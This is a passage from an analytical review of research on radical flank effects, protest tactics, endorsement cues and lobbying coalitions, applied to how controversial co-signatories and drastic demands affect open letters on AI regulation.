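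These experiments are consistent with a small gain for moderates in some settings but not others. None reports that a radical group reduced support for a separate moderate group. Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of the wider literature, as summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radicals can help or hurt moderates, and are more likely to hurt them when they use violence. In the experiments above, though, moderates made their clearest gains beside groups that threw stones or injured a guard. People may more readily forgive a moderate group for someone else's violence when that violence is fictional.

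### When moderates take a public position on the radicals

The moderates in these experiments said nothing about the radicals. *They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, none of them activists, that used a German version of Simpson and colleagues' climate material. The first group again used either moderate or radical tactics, but this time the second, moderate group either endorsed the first group's actions or distanced itself from them.

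When the moderates endorsed the first group, that group's tactics made hardly any difference to support for the moderates. Average support was 3.84 if the first group had marched and 3.96 if it had used radical tactics, a gap of 0.07 standard deviations that could easily be chance. When the moderates distanced themselves from the first group, support was 3.72 if that group was moderate and 4.60 if it was radical, a gap of 0.48 standard deviations. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, where the moderates were silent about the other group, the gap was in between, at 0.14.

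Distancing themselves from another group helped moderates only when that group was radical. Moderates who criticised other moderates gained no support and came across as slightly less warm.

The study attributes the gain to contrast. Moderates who distanced themselves from the radicals seemed less radical, and people identified with them more. A simpler explanation would also fit. Most people dislike vandalism, and a group that condemns it shows that it shares their opinion. If so, the radicals help mainly by giving moderates a chance to say something popular.

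The endorsement result is the more surprising of the two. Moderates who applauded vandals were no less popular than moderates who applauded a peaceful march. But they missed the 0.64 points of extra support they could have had by disowning the vandals, and a group that never disowns them will not notice this loss.

The study surveyed the general public and excluded activists, so it can't show what distancing does inside a movement. The radicals' supporters may stop sharing information, lending volunteers or signing things. In Gupta's game, moderates who break away can lose the movement to their rivals.

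### Do extreme demands produce contrast?

AI letters differ mainly in agenda, so it matters a lot whether Simpson and colleagues were right that agendas don't count. Their explanation is that people learn more about a group from its actions, such as throwing stones, than from its mission statement, which may be public relations.

But six American survey experiments on policy proposals suggest the opposite. Participants compared a moderate liberal policy with a moderate conservative one, and some also saw an extreme proposal. The extreme proposal made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist, and more people preferred that policy. Participants' own positions on the issue did not change.

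A voter's support for a policy can change even when her own position doesn't. In a made-up example, AI policies are on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a permanent ban), and a voter stands at 50. She places voluntary company codes at 35 and compulsory safety tests at 70, so she prefers the codes, which are 15 points away from her rather than 20. Then she hears about a campaign for a permanent ban, and compulsory tests seem less drastic. She now places them at 60, only 10 points away, and prefers them to the codes.

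One reason extreme demands worked in the policy experiments but not in Simpson and colleagues' experiments may be that the policy proposals lay on a common scale. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, Climate Action Today always had a deadline for fossil fuels, whereas the moderate group, Global Warming Warning, wanted to educate the public, spread the scientific consensus and develop good practices for local communities. Global Warming Warning had no timetable that could seem sensible by comparison.

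The radical agenda was also a weaker treatment than the radical tactics. On 100-point scales, people rated the radical climate agenda 26 points more radical than the moderate one, and the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the marches. If contrast grows with the distance between the radical and moderate groups, the agenda should have had a smaller effect, which would have been harder to detect.

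The averages for the four combinations give another reason for doubt. Among people who read about a group with moderate tactics, as any group of letter-writers would be, support for the moderates was higher in both studies when that group had a radical agenda (5.12 against 4.90, and 70.19 against 68.44). Neither difference is significant alone. Pooled, and assuming groups of equal size, they come to about 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.19. That range includes both zero and the 0.14 that radical tactics produced. When the first group was violent, support for the moderates was slightly lower if it also had a radical agenda, which pulls the overall effect of agenda towards zero.

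This is weak evidence. Researchers who analyze half of an experiment after seeing the results can usually find an apparent effect, and the tests for a difference between the two halves were not statistically significant. But the data don't rule out an effect from a radical demand by a peaceful group. A study would need nearly 2,000 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.09.

The policy experiments are probably the better guide to the effects of separate AI letters, because readers can place the letters' demands on one scale. A ban on superintelligence, a six-month pause and a request for tools that could slow development all concern roughly the same issue, which is how far governments should be able to hold AI back. Readers could not place the demands of the two climate groups on one scale.

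### What happens to the activists and their cause

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in all six of its experiments that radical tactics reduced support for the groups that used them. The French study found the same, and support fell further when the protest was more extreme.

*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) tested the effect of obstruction while keeping nearly everything else constant. Its 1,698 German participants read about climate activists protesting at the Ministry of Transport in Berlin, either in the park next to the building or on the adjacent street, which they blocked. Support for the action was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the protest in the park and 5.9 for the blockade. Support was no higher (5.6) in a third version, in which drivers attacked the protesters.

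An extreme demand can also reduce support for the group that makes it. In Simpson and colleagues' animal-rights experiment, support for the first group on a seven-point scale was 4.46 with the moderate agenda and 2.53 with the radical one. Radical tactics reduced its support by only about half as much. People who ask for a great deal may make others look reasonable, but they are likely to be unpopular themselves.

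Researchers disagree much more about whether extreme protests reduce support for the cause. In five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma*, people who disliked the protest also supported the movement's central aim less. In France, extreme protests lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. But Joly and colleagues found no change in support for the protesters' demands. Jarren Nylund and colleagues also found no harm to the wider cause in two experiments described in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In the second, with 511 people in the UK, a blockade with spray paint made people think less of the activists but left them more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than a peaceful rally did.

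Some of this disagreement may come from what the researchers asked. Concern about a problem is different from support for a particular tax, and a protest could easily raise concern while lowering support for the tax. The French study was also large enough to detect small losses that a study of 500 people would miss, though that doesn't explain why concern rose in the British one.

Joly and colleagues also asked how people felt about Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement and the more moderate of Germany's two best-known climate groups. Reading about a blockade rather than a protest in the park made no difference to those feelings. Last Generation, the radical group, had long been blocking German roads by then, and 23% of the people who read about the protest in the park later recalled a blockade that the article didn't mention. When the public already has such a firm picture of a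 movement, one more article will not change it much. AI protest groups are much less familiar, so a first widely reported blockade could have more effect.

### From protest groups to letters

These experiments are mildly encouraging for an institute that signs nothing with the radicals. It can expect to gain a little or nothing from their presence, and will probably gain more if it disowns what they do. The same applies to the organisers of a modest letter when someone else publishes a drastic one, provided that readers see the two demands as differing only in degree.

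The organisers of the drastic letter have more reason to worry. Lermen argued that a new moderate position makes the existing one look extreme, and Dasch and colleagues found some evidence for this. In their American study, support for the violent group was 2.70 when the other group was also violent, but 1.91 when the other group was peaceful. In their British study, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Both studies concern violence, so they are only indirect evidence about demands. Still, they suggest that the signatories of a call to prohibit superintelligence could lose support when AI company employees publish something milder.

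The experiments provide little direct evidence about disliked co-signatories such as Bannon. The nearest parallel is the moderate Austrian group that endorsed the radicals, which did no worse than a group that endorsed moderates. But participants could still judge the group endorsing the radicals by its own marches and aims, which readers of a shared letter can't do.

The groups in these experiments also got their bad reputations from what they did or demanded for the cause. Most people who dislike Musk or Bannon have reasons that are unrelated to AI and depend heavily on party. Simpson and colleagues found that Republicans, Democrats and independents reacted similarly to the radical flank, but a letter signed by Bannon is unlikely to get such similar reactions across parties.

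## Studies of real movements

In the experiments, researchers decided who would read about radicals, but in real movements, whatever causes radicals to appear may also affect the moderates. If a government stalls on a popular reform, some impatient people may form radical groups while others send money to moderate ones. The moderates' income would then rise just after the radicals appeared, even if the radicals had done nothing to help them. Reverse causation is also possible. A failing moderate group may lose its most frustrated members to a radical one, and someone who looks only at the dates could conclude that the radicals caused the failure.

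The advantage of studying real movements is that the public already knows the groups, opponents get to reply, and researchers can follow money, laws and campaigns for years.

### Money and laws in the civil rights movement

Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975 for revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists look respectable by comparison. According to Chenoweth and Schock's summary in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), she also described the radicals as pushing mainstream groups by demanding more than the moderates were willing to do. Freeman described only one movement and did not compare it with a similar movement that lacked radicals.

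In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, Haines challenged the common belief that black militants had provoked a white backlash against moderate civil rights groups. He reasoned that a backlash would have led outsiders to give the moderates less money. To test this, he collected figures on the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, including gifts and grants from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. He ranked the National Urban League as the most moderate, followed by the NAACP. He ranked the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) as the most radical, just beyond the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE).

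According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's book, the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957. The whole movement's income grew dramatically in the 1960s, while that of SNCC and CORE fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income. Because the total grew so much, donors can't simply have moved a fixed sum from the radicals to the moderates.

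Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of the data on outside income, partly because CORE and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference would not disclose their full accounts. His main claim is about the moderates' income, for which he had better records, so the gaps weaken it less than they weaken any claim about how much the radicals lost.

Even perfect financial records wouldn't show why donors gave. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's largest grants in this field in the late 1960s went to the Urban League and the NAACP, because it preferred established organisations working in education and law. Black Power may have made those organisations look like the sensible choice, as Haines would say, but a large foundation might have chosen them anyway, and both explanations predict the same income.

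Morgan also objects to the choice of organisations. Haines argued that the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers made the moderates more acceptable, but neither group is among the seven organisations he chose. Writers also disagree about who counts as a radical. The research group Social Change Lab describes King's organisation as one of the radical groups that brought money to the NAACP, while Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, writing in The Conversation, describe King as the moderate whom Malcolm X made more acceptable. Both descriptions may be right for different years, but a historian who can assign the labels afterwards can nearly always find a radical to credit for a moderate's success.

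Haines also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed during a racial crisis and which met demands that moderates had been making for years. Chenoweth and Schock reply that studies like this one confuse means with ends, since money and attention help a movement only if it goes on to win. They cite work by Omar Wasow on thousands of US counties in the 1960s and 1970s, which found that the Republican vote share was higher near violent protests, while frequent nonviolent protest favoured the Democrats. The same riots could therefore have brought the NAACP more money and helped elect politicians who promised law and order.

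A 2022 article in Waging Nonviolence, a magazine for activists, cited Haines in defence of disruptive climate groups and called the theory "fairly well demonstrated in history". That claim is too strong, because Haines's evidence comes from one movement and nearly half of the income data is estimated or missing.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945, which avoided the problem of choosing a single movement that happened to fit a theory. He found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed if a more militant one was pursuing the same interests.

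Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006. All had drastic aims, such as removing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding, so the researchers could hold the agenda roughly constant and ask only about violence. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its aims.

| Armed group alongside the campaign | Campaigns | Fully successful |
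|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| One that emerged from within the campaign | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| A separate one in the same country | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Chenoweth and Schock found that armed groups in general had no statistically significant effect on movements' success rates. The rate was about 15 percentage points lower when armed groups were present, with a margin of error from 33 points lower to 4 points higher. The study is too small to distinguish moderate harm from no effect, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

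In its summary of the study, the War Prevention Initiative attributes the lack of a relationship to good and bad effects that cancel out. Chenoweth and Schock offer that as only one possible explanation, and another is that armed groups don't affect the outcome.

Campaigns did worst when the armed group came from their own ranks. That would fit the theory of assimilation, since the public would find it harder to tell the campaign and the armed group apart. However, the difference from entirely peaceful campaigns was significant only by a lenient standard (*p* = 0.09), and not after the researchers controlled for other factors. With so few campaigns, the gap between 41% and 53% could also easily be due to chance.

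Chenoweth and Schock estimate that campaigns with an armed group beside them drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with 100,000 for other campaigns, after adjusting for the country's population. Larger campaigns succeeded more often. When they took participation into account, the estimated penalty for having an armed group fell from 15 points to 3, though they had the necessary data for only 80 campaigns. We would expect this if armed groups hurt campaigns by keeping ordinary people at home.

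We would also expect this if people take up arms because few others are coming to the marches. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge this, and it influenced their choice of four cases to study in detail. In each case, the armed struggle began either before the peaceful campaign or when participation was at its peak, so low turnout can't have caused it. They found strong negative effects in the two failed campaigns, Burma in 1988 and South Africa from 1952 to 1961. In the two successful ones, the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and South Africa from 1983 to 1994, they found both positive and negative effects. These cases show how armed groups can help or hurt, but not how often they do, because Chenoweth and Schock deliberately picked two failures and two successes, and all four had armed groups.

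Guerrillas under a dictatorship are very different from people who sign a letter. The finding about participation may carry over best, since a letter also needs people to be willing to join. Chenoweth and Schock also mention a closer parallel, Deana Rohlinger's study of the American anti-abortion movement. She found that moderate organisations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid ones, but had to distance themselves when the extremists turned to violence.

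### Climate groups before and after the blockades

In November 2022, activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of the same people afterwards about Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental organisation. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

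Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But the COP27 climate summit began the day before the blockade and continued for a week after it, and Social Change Lab accepts that the summit could explain the overall rise. Its case for a radical flank effect depends instead on the finding that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

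That relationship is small. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, and each additional point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support, which implies a rise in support of about 0.02 points. Average support actually rose by 0.06. If both estimates are in the survey's own units, as seems likely, Just Stop Oil can account for about a third of the increase, or a little under one of the 2.6 percentage points.

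Even this third is open to doubt, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have seen more of both the blockade and the summit. Social Change Lab answers that if the summit were responsible, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been associated with greater support for climate policies, and it was not. This is a good answer, though coverage of a summit might improve people's opinion of a familiar charity without changing their minds about policy.

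Some respondents may also have wanted to look well informed. About 60% claimed to have heard of an organisation that didn't exist. Comparing each person's answers before and after corrects for exaggeration that stayed constant, but not for a change in how much people wanted to impress.

The gain was also limited to attitudes. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not make people more willing to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, donate to it or attend its events.

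There were also signs of polarisation. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they felt little connection with Friends of the Earth, and more if they felt a strong one. This pattern was statistically significant when Social Change Lab compared people's overall levels of awareness and support. That comparison doesn't show that the protests changed anyone, because committed environmentalists and committed sceptics may both follow climate news more than other people do. Changes between the two surveys showed a similar pattern, but it could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.14).

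Mayrhofer and colleagues found a clearer split in a study of German news. They collected 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future and Last Generation, which held its first road blockade in January 2022. They had a language model rate attitudes to Fridays for Future on a five-point scale and checked a sample of its ratings against human ratings.

Attitudes to Fridays for Future would have changed over these years anyway, so the researchers used coverage of Fridays for Future itself as a baseline. If attitudes to Fridays for Future were better after ten more articles about Last Generation than after ten more about Fridays for Future, they counted the difference as a positive radical flank effect. The table shows how the odds of a more favourable attitude changed when the number of articles in the previous 30 days rose by ten.

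| Where the attitude appeared | Ten more articles on Last Generation | Ten more articles on Fridays for Future | Radical flank effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | little change | fell | positive |
| Comments in a left-leaning outlet | rose 7% | fell 10% | positive |
| Comments in a right-leaning outlet | fell 5% | rose 4% | negative |

The positive effect in the news articles depends heavily on the baseline. Journalists became less favourable towards Fridays for Future after repeated coverage of it, but not after coverage of Last Generation. Compared with no protest coverage at all, the benefit would more or less disappear, so the effect doesn't mean that Last Generation made journalists warmer towards Fridays for Future. In the comments, the effects go in the same directions with either baseline.

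Neither the arrival of Last Generation nor the total coverage it had received produced a reliable long-term gain for Fridays for Future. The only long-term loss was in the left-leaning comments, among the same sympathetic readers who had produced the short-term benefit. There, every 100 articles about Fridays for Future were associated with a 14% rise in the odds of a more favourable comment, but every 100 about Last Generation were associated with a rise of only 7%.

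Mayrhofer and colleagues analysed comments from only two outlets, *Zeit* and *Welt*, which supplied almost all of the comments. The difference could therefore reflect something about these outlets other than their politics. Comments can also change without anyone changing their mind, because a blockade might draw in hostile readers who had never commented on Fridays for Future.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Simpson and colleagues, who found that Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly to radicals. The results may differ because German readers, unlike the participants in those experiments, already had opinions of both groups and got their news from outlets with their own editorial views.

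### Whether the radicals hurt their own cause

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, distinguish four things people may mean when they call a protest counterproductive. A protest can affect public opinion or public policy, either on the protesters' demands or toward the movement itself. The paper applies these distinctions to Just Stop Oil's three years of disruption, using press coverage and opinion polls.

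| | The demand | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | No lasting turn against climate policy | Unclear, though only 16% viewed Just Stop Oil favourably |
| Public policy | No harm found; the Labour government kept its ban on new North Sea oil and gas licences | Possibly harmful; ministers cited the group to justify laws against protest |

The top-left result needs the most careful interpretation. Just Stop Oil's main demand was an end to new oil and gas licences. In May 2023, more people supported such a ban than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. By February 2025, supporters outnumbered opponents again. Most of the shift came from Conservative voters, at a time when the Conservative government was attacking Labour for promising the ban. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

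Berglund and colleagues blame the government's campaign rather than the protesters, partly because hardly anyone knew what the protesters wanted. In a small survey that July, only 17 of 250 people could describe the demand reasonably accurately. But a minister can put voters off a policy by linking it to a group, even if they don't know exactly what the group wants. This looks a lot like an attempt to discredit the main rival party's policy by associating it with an unpopular group. It may have worked for a while among Conservatives, who were the least likely to vote for that rival anyway. Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly in favour of the ban. Ministers also argued that Britain should depend less on imported energy after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the polls can't separate the effect of that argument from the effect of the association.

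Just Stop Oil received considerably more press coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, but only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. Nearly as many of the articles were classified under tennis as under climate change, because the group had disrupted so many sporting events.

Coverage of Just Stop Oil also became less informative as the group became more notorious. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group clearly stated its demand. In June 2023, only 2 of 34 did, even though the *Guardian* was among the friendlier papers. The *Daily Mail* used "eco-zealots" in almost a third of its articles about the group. Organisers who recruit a notorious signatory for publicity also risk getting coverage that leaves out what their letter asks for.

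The number of British articles mentioning oil or gas licences did rise, though, from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, and increases that year often came shortly after increases in coverage of Just Stop Oil. The timing suggests that the protests helped, but both kinds of coverage would probably have risen anyway, because the government was making decisions about licences that summer and brought up Just Stop Oil when defending them. Berglund and colleagues say they can't tell whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

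### A radical demand and the terms of debate

Just Stop Oil used radical tactics to support a demand that the main opposition party shared. Most controversial AI letters instead use very mild tactics to ask for something drastic. The closest study of a movement like that is Schifeling and Hoffman's 2019 paper on the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

In 2012, McKibben and his organisation, 350.org, began mobilising students to make universities sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. While other campaigners wanted limits on carbon across all industries, McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" and set out to make it disreputable. The campaign achieved little financially. After five years, few institutions had sold their holdings, and the campaign had barely affected the big companies' share prices.

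Schifeling and Hoffman used text-analysis software to trace how 42,000 news articles discussed climate change between 2011 and 2015. They report in The Conversation that divestment spread rapidly as a topic, and that milder ideas such as a carbon tax gained ground with it. Business publications took up the related idea of "stranded assets", reserves of coal, oil and gas that might lose their value because nobody would be allowed to burn them. Vox (2017) discussed the result as a possible "McKibben Effect".

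If they are right, a demand can fail and still make other policies easier to discuss. Tegmark hoped for something similar from the pause letter.

However, the direction of influence is uncertain. The think tank Carbon Tracker published the report *Unburnable Carbon* in 2011, and McKibben used its figures in the magazine article that launched his campaign. So at least one of the ideas he is said to have brought into the mainstream came from financial analysts, who might have reached the business press without him, though more slowly.

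A study that begins in 2011 also starts when interest in climate policy was unusually low, so some recovery was likely with or without a radical. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman says that few journalists were writing about stranded assets or cap-and-trade (a system of tradable permits to pollute) before McKibben's campaign. But a cap-and-trade bill had passed the US House of Representatives in 2009 and then failed in the Senate.

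Schifeling and Hoffman found that Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism itself for climate change, had much less influence on the debate than McKibben's campaign. They suggest that a position can be too radical to move the mainstream. That may be so, but McKibben was running a campaign on many campuses while Klein had written a book, and this difference in organisation could also explain the result.

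The study measures what newspapers discussed, so it can't show whether readers came to support a carbon tax. Its most useful finding for the organisers of letters may be that, as divestment turned into a question of financial risk, investors, insurance companies and the Governor of the Bank of England began making the case too. They could do this in their own words, without endorsing McKibben's. A central banker would probably not have signed a letter that called oil companies public enemies.

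## Research on endorsers and mixed coalitions

Signing an open letter is a way of endorsing it, and political scientists have studied endorsements far more than letters. In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same policy, but only some people learn who supports it, which researchers call a source cue. If people who receive the cue like the policy less than people who don't, the endorser's name must have put them off. These experiments are more relevant than the work on radical flanks to how Bannon's signature affects people's view of a letter, although none of them concerned AI letters.

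### Liked and disliked leaders

In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) reports experiments from the 2008 US presidential campaign. Participants gave their opinions on immigration reform and housing foreclosures. One randomly chosen group read only a description of each policy, another also read that Barack Obama supported it, and a third read that John McCain did.

Republicans became more likely to oppose a policy when Obama supported it, and Democrats when McCain did. Neither politician's endorsement increased support within his own party. George W. Bush's endorsement also repelled Democrats without attracting Republicans. Party labels did not polarise people in the same way, which suggests that a famous politician's signature is riskier than a party organisation's.

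If these effects were additive, a letter signed by one leader from each party would do worse than an anonymous one, because each name would repel the other party's supporters and attract nobody.

There is good reason to doubt this, because each participant heard about only Obama or only McCain, although Nicholson notes that the two took the same position on both policies. A Democrat who read that McCain supported a policy could easily have assumed that Obama opposed it. Readers who see Susan Rice's name next to Bannon's can't make that kind of mistake.

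The finding that liked leaders don't attract people may also be less general than it looks. In the middle of a campaign, many partisans could probably already guess their own candidate's position, so they learned little from the cue.

### Separating the message from the speaker

In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) tested how much a speaker's identity adds to the effect of a message. They ran an online experiment in late 2020 with 13,099 American Republicans and Democrats. They took two excerpts from a speech by Barack Obama and two from a speech by Donald Trump. For each president, one excerpt was favourable to immigrants and the other was tough on illegal immigration. Some participants heard a president deliver an excerpt, others heard an actor read the same words without being told whose they were, and a control group heard nothing. The researchers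 then combined each participant's answers to 16 questions into an index of views on immigration.

The words themselves usually moved people in both parties 2% to 5% towards the position the actor had read, even though the excerpts contained political appeals rather than evidence.

Knowing the speaker made a further difference only when a president contradicted his party's usual line among his own party's voters. Trump's pro-immigrant excerpt lowered Republicans' anti-immigrant score by 6.9%, and his identity accounted for 60% of that change. Obama's tough excerpt lowered Democrats' pro-immigrant score by 7.6%, and his identity accounted for 44%.

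Afrouzi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a speaker's influence depends on how surprising he is and how reliable the listener thinks he is. When she learns who is speaking, her belief that a proposal is good changes by

(1 − *p*) × (*b*₁ − *b*₂),

where *p* is the probability she had already given to that speaker, *b*₁ is her belief if the words are his, and *b*₂ is her belief if they are someone else's. Suppose a Republican thinks a proposal has a 0.7 chance of being good if it comes from Trump and a 0.5 chance if it comes from anyone else. If she had thought there was only a 10% chance that she was listening to Trump, finding out raises her belief by 0.18. If she had been 90% sure, it rises by only 0.02.

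When a reader distrusts a signatory, learning that he signed lowers her belief in the letter's claim, and lowers it most when she least expected him to sign. An unlikely signatory can therefore help a letter more than an expected one among readers who trust him, and hurt it more among readers who don't.

In the experiment, though, opposing leaders did no detectable harm. Democrats who heard Trump give the pro-immigrant excerpt held much the same views afterward as those who heard the actor. This can be reconciled with Nicholson's result, because Nicholson asked about the policy that the leader had endorsed, whereas Afrouzi and colleagues asked about immigration in general. Similarly, a Democrat might refuse to support a ban on superintelligence because Bannon wants one, yet remain as worried about AI as before.

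The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Each version had about 545 Republicans and 650 Democrats, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, or somewhat less with the statistical controls the researchers used.

Some participants instead heard one of the presidents pardon a Thanksgiving turkey. This did not change either party's views on immigration, so a reminder of a disliked politician was not enough alone to affect opinions.

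### Unexpected endorsers

Real elections also provide evidence about surprise. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, using daily surveys that covered 32,014 people. They compared the voting intentions of each newspaper's readers before and after it published its endorsement. They also estimated how likely each newspaper had been to endorse the Democrat, based on its ownership and its readers' earlier preferences between the candidates.

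By Chiang and Knight's estimates, the *New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, and its endorsement won over less than 1% of its readers. The *Dallas Morning News*'s predictable endorsement of Bush also won over less than 1%. The more surprising endorsements by the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* each won over about 3%.

These figures for individual papers come from a model rather than separate measurements. The model assumes that readers allow for a paper's bias, and it implies that an endorsement from a paper with a 10% chance of backing the candidate has nine times the influence of one from a paper with a 90% chance. When Knight and Chiang instead treated all endorsements as equally credible, the average effect was too small to detect.

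The evidence for the model is fairly good but not conclusive. The result was only marginally significant with a separate trend for each newspaper, and it was not significant when a newspaper's leaning was based on everyone in its area rather than on its readers. The journal version, Chiang and Knight (2011), also reports the main finding that credible endorsements have more influence.

People choose their newspaper and presumably trust it somewhat, just as most Republicans in the other experiment trusted Trump. So both studies found that surprise helps with a friendly audience. By that reasoning, Bannon's signature might persuade his followers, especially any who expected a conservative to oppose new rules for business. Neither study gives much reason to think it would persuade Democrats.

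### What an endorsement does to the endorser

An endorsement can also change what people think of the endorser. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans the following summer. A random half were told about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The table shows the effect of being told about the endorsement, in standard deviations, on the 3,885 participants who preferred Biden or Trump.

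| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Belief that Biden would have handled COVID better | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |

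The first figure is about six times the size of the radical flank effect that Simpson and colleagues found. Although Biden supporters outnumbered Trump supporters by about three to two, average trust that *Nature* was well informed fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, because the losses were much larger than the gains. The endorsement did not noticeably help Biden either.

Reading about the endorsement also changed Trump supporters' behaviour. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. About 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 37% of those who had read about the journal's design.

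Surprise again made the effect larger. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who had been sure there was one. This fits with their having learned something about the journal, rather than the experiment having briefly put them in a partisan mood.

Endorsing a presidential candidate is about as partisan as a scientific journal can get, so this finding doesn't mean that all political statements are dangerous for scientists to sign. Zhang contrasts the result with an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. A letter calling for AI rules is more like arguing for those policies than like endorsing Biden.

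The letter may no longer look that way with Bannon's name on it. Some readers might see the scientist as his political ally, though Rice's signature would make that less likely. Zhang also measured trust only once, right after people read the message, so the damage may have faded. Even so, scientists have reason to be wary of who else is signing, because their reputations are at risk.

Mixed coalitions can also attract signatories. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they take bipartisanship as a sign that the coalition is likely to succeed. A campaigner looking for signs that an open letter will succeed may therefore welcome a signatory whom a cautious professor wants to avoid.

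### Lawmakers and officials

Officials may judge a list of supporters differently than voters do, because officials need to know who will object to a decision and who will defend it. Studies of lobbying coalitions measure how officials judge such lists more directly than opinion surveys do.

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Junk counted a coalition as diverse if it combined different types of interests, such as business associations and campaigning organisations, and measured success by how closely policy matched what the coalition wanted. Diverse coalitions did better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted little.

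Junk had predicted such a difference. When many groups are fighting over an issue, policymakers worry that a decision without broad support will hurt them politically. The members of a mixed coalition also have more reason to overcome their differences. On a quiet issue these advantages are weaker, but members still have to coordinate with partners unlike themselves and risk their reputations by doing so.

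Geoff Lorenz studied more than 4,700 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2005 and 2014 to see which ones committees formally considered, a stage most bills never reach. He writes in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committees favoured bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

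Lorenz's explanation is that a committee chair has limited time and doesn't want to spend it on a bill that will fail later. Varied support is a sign that the bill can win over varied legislators. It fits this explanation that the diversity of supporters mattered more when the two parties shared control of government and bills were harder to pass.

*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) comes closest to open letters because it examines texts signed by several organisations. Before a US federal agency finalises a rule, it must let the public comment on a draft. Dwidar collected jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015 and measured how much of the comments' wording reappeared in the final rules.

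This study distinguishes organisational diversity from bipartisanship. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar's example of organisational diversity was Sony, a business, working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group. The ACLU working with the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights lobby, would be bipartisan. Organisationally diverse coalitions had considerably more influence on the final rules, but bipartisan ones did not.

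*Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,914 climate-related bills in the California Assembly from 2001 to 2020. Committees stopped 41% of the bills, while only 2% passed committee and then lost a floor vote. Organisations can send a letter of support to the committee considering a bill, and the committee's published analysis lists those that did. Bills with a more diverse set of letter writers were more likely to get through committee, particularly when well-established organisations did little or no lobbying on them.

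| Study | What counts as diversity | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
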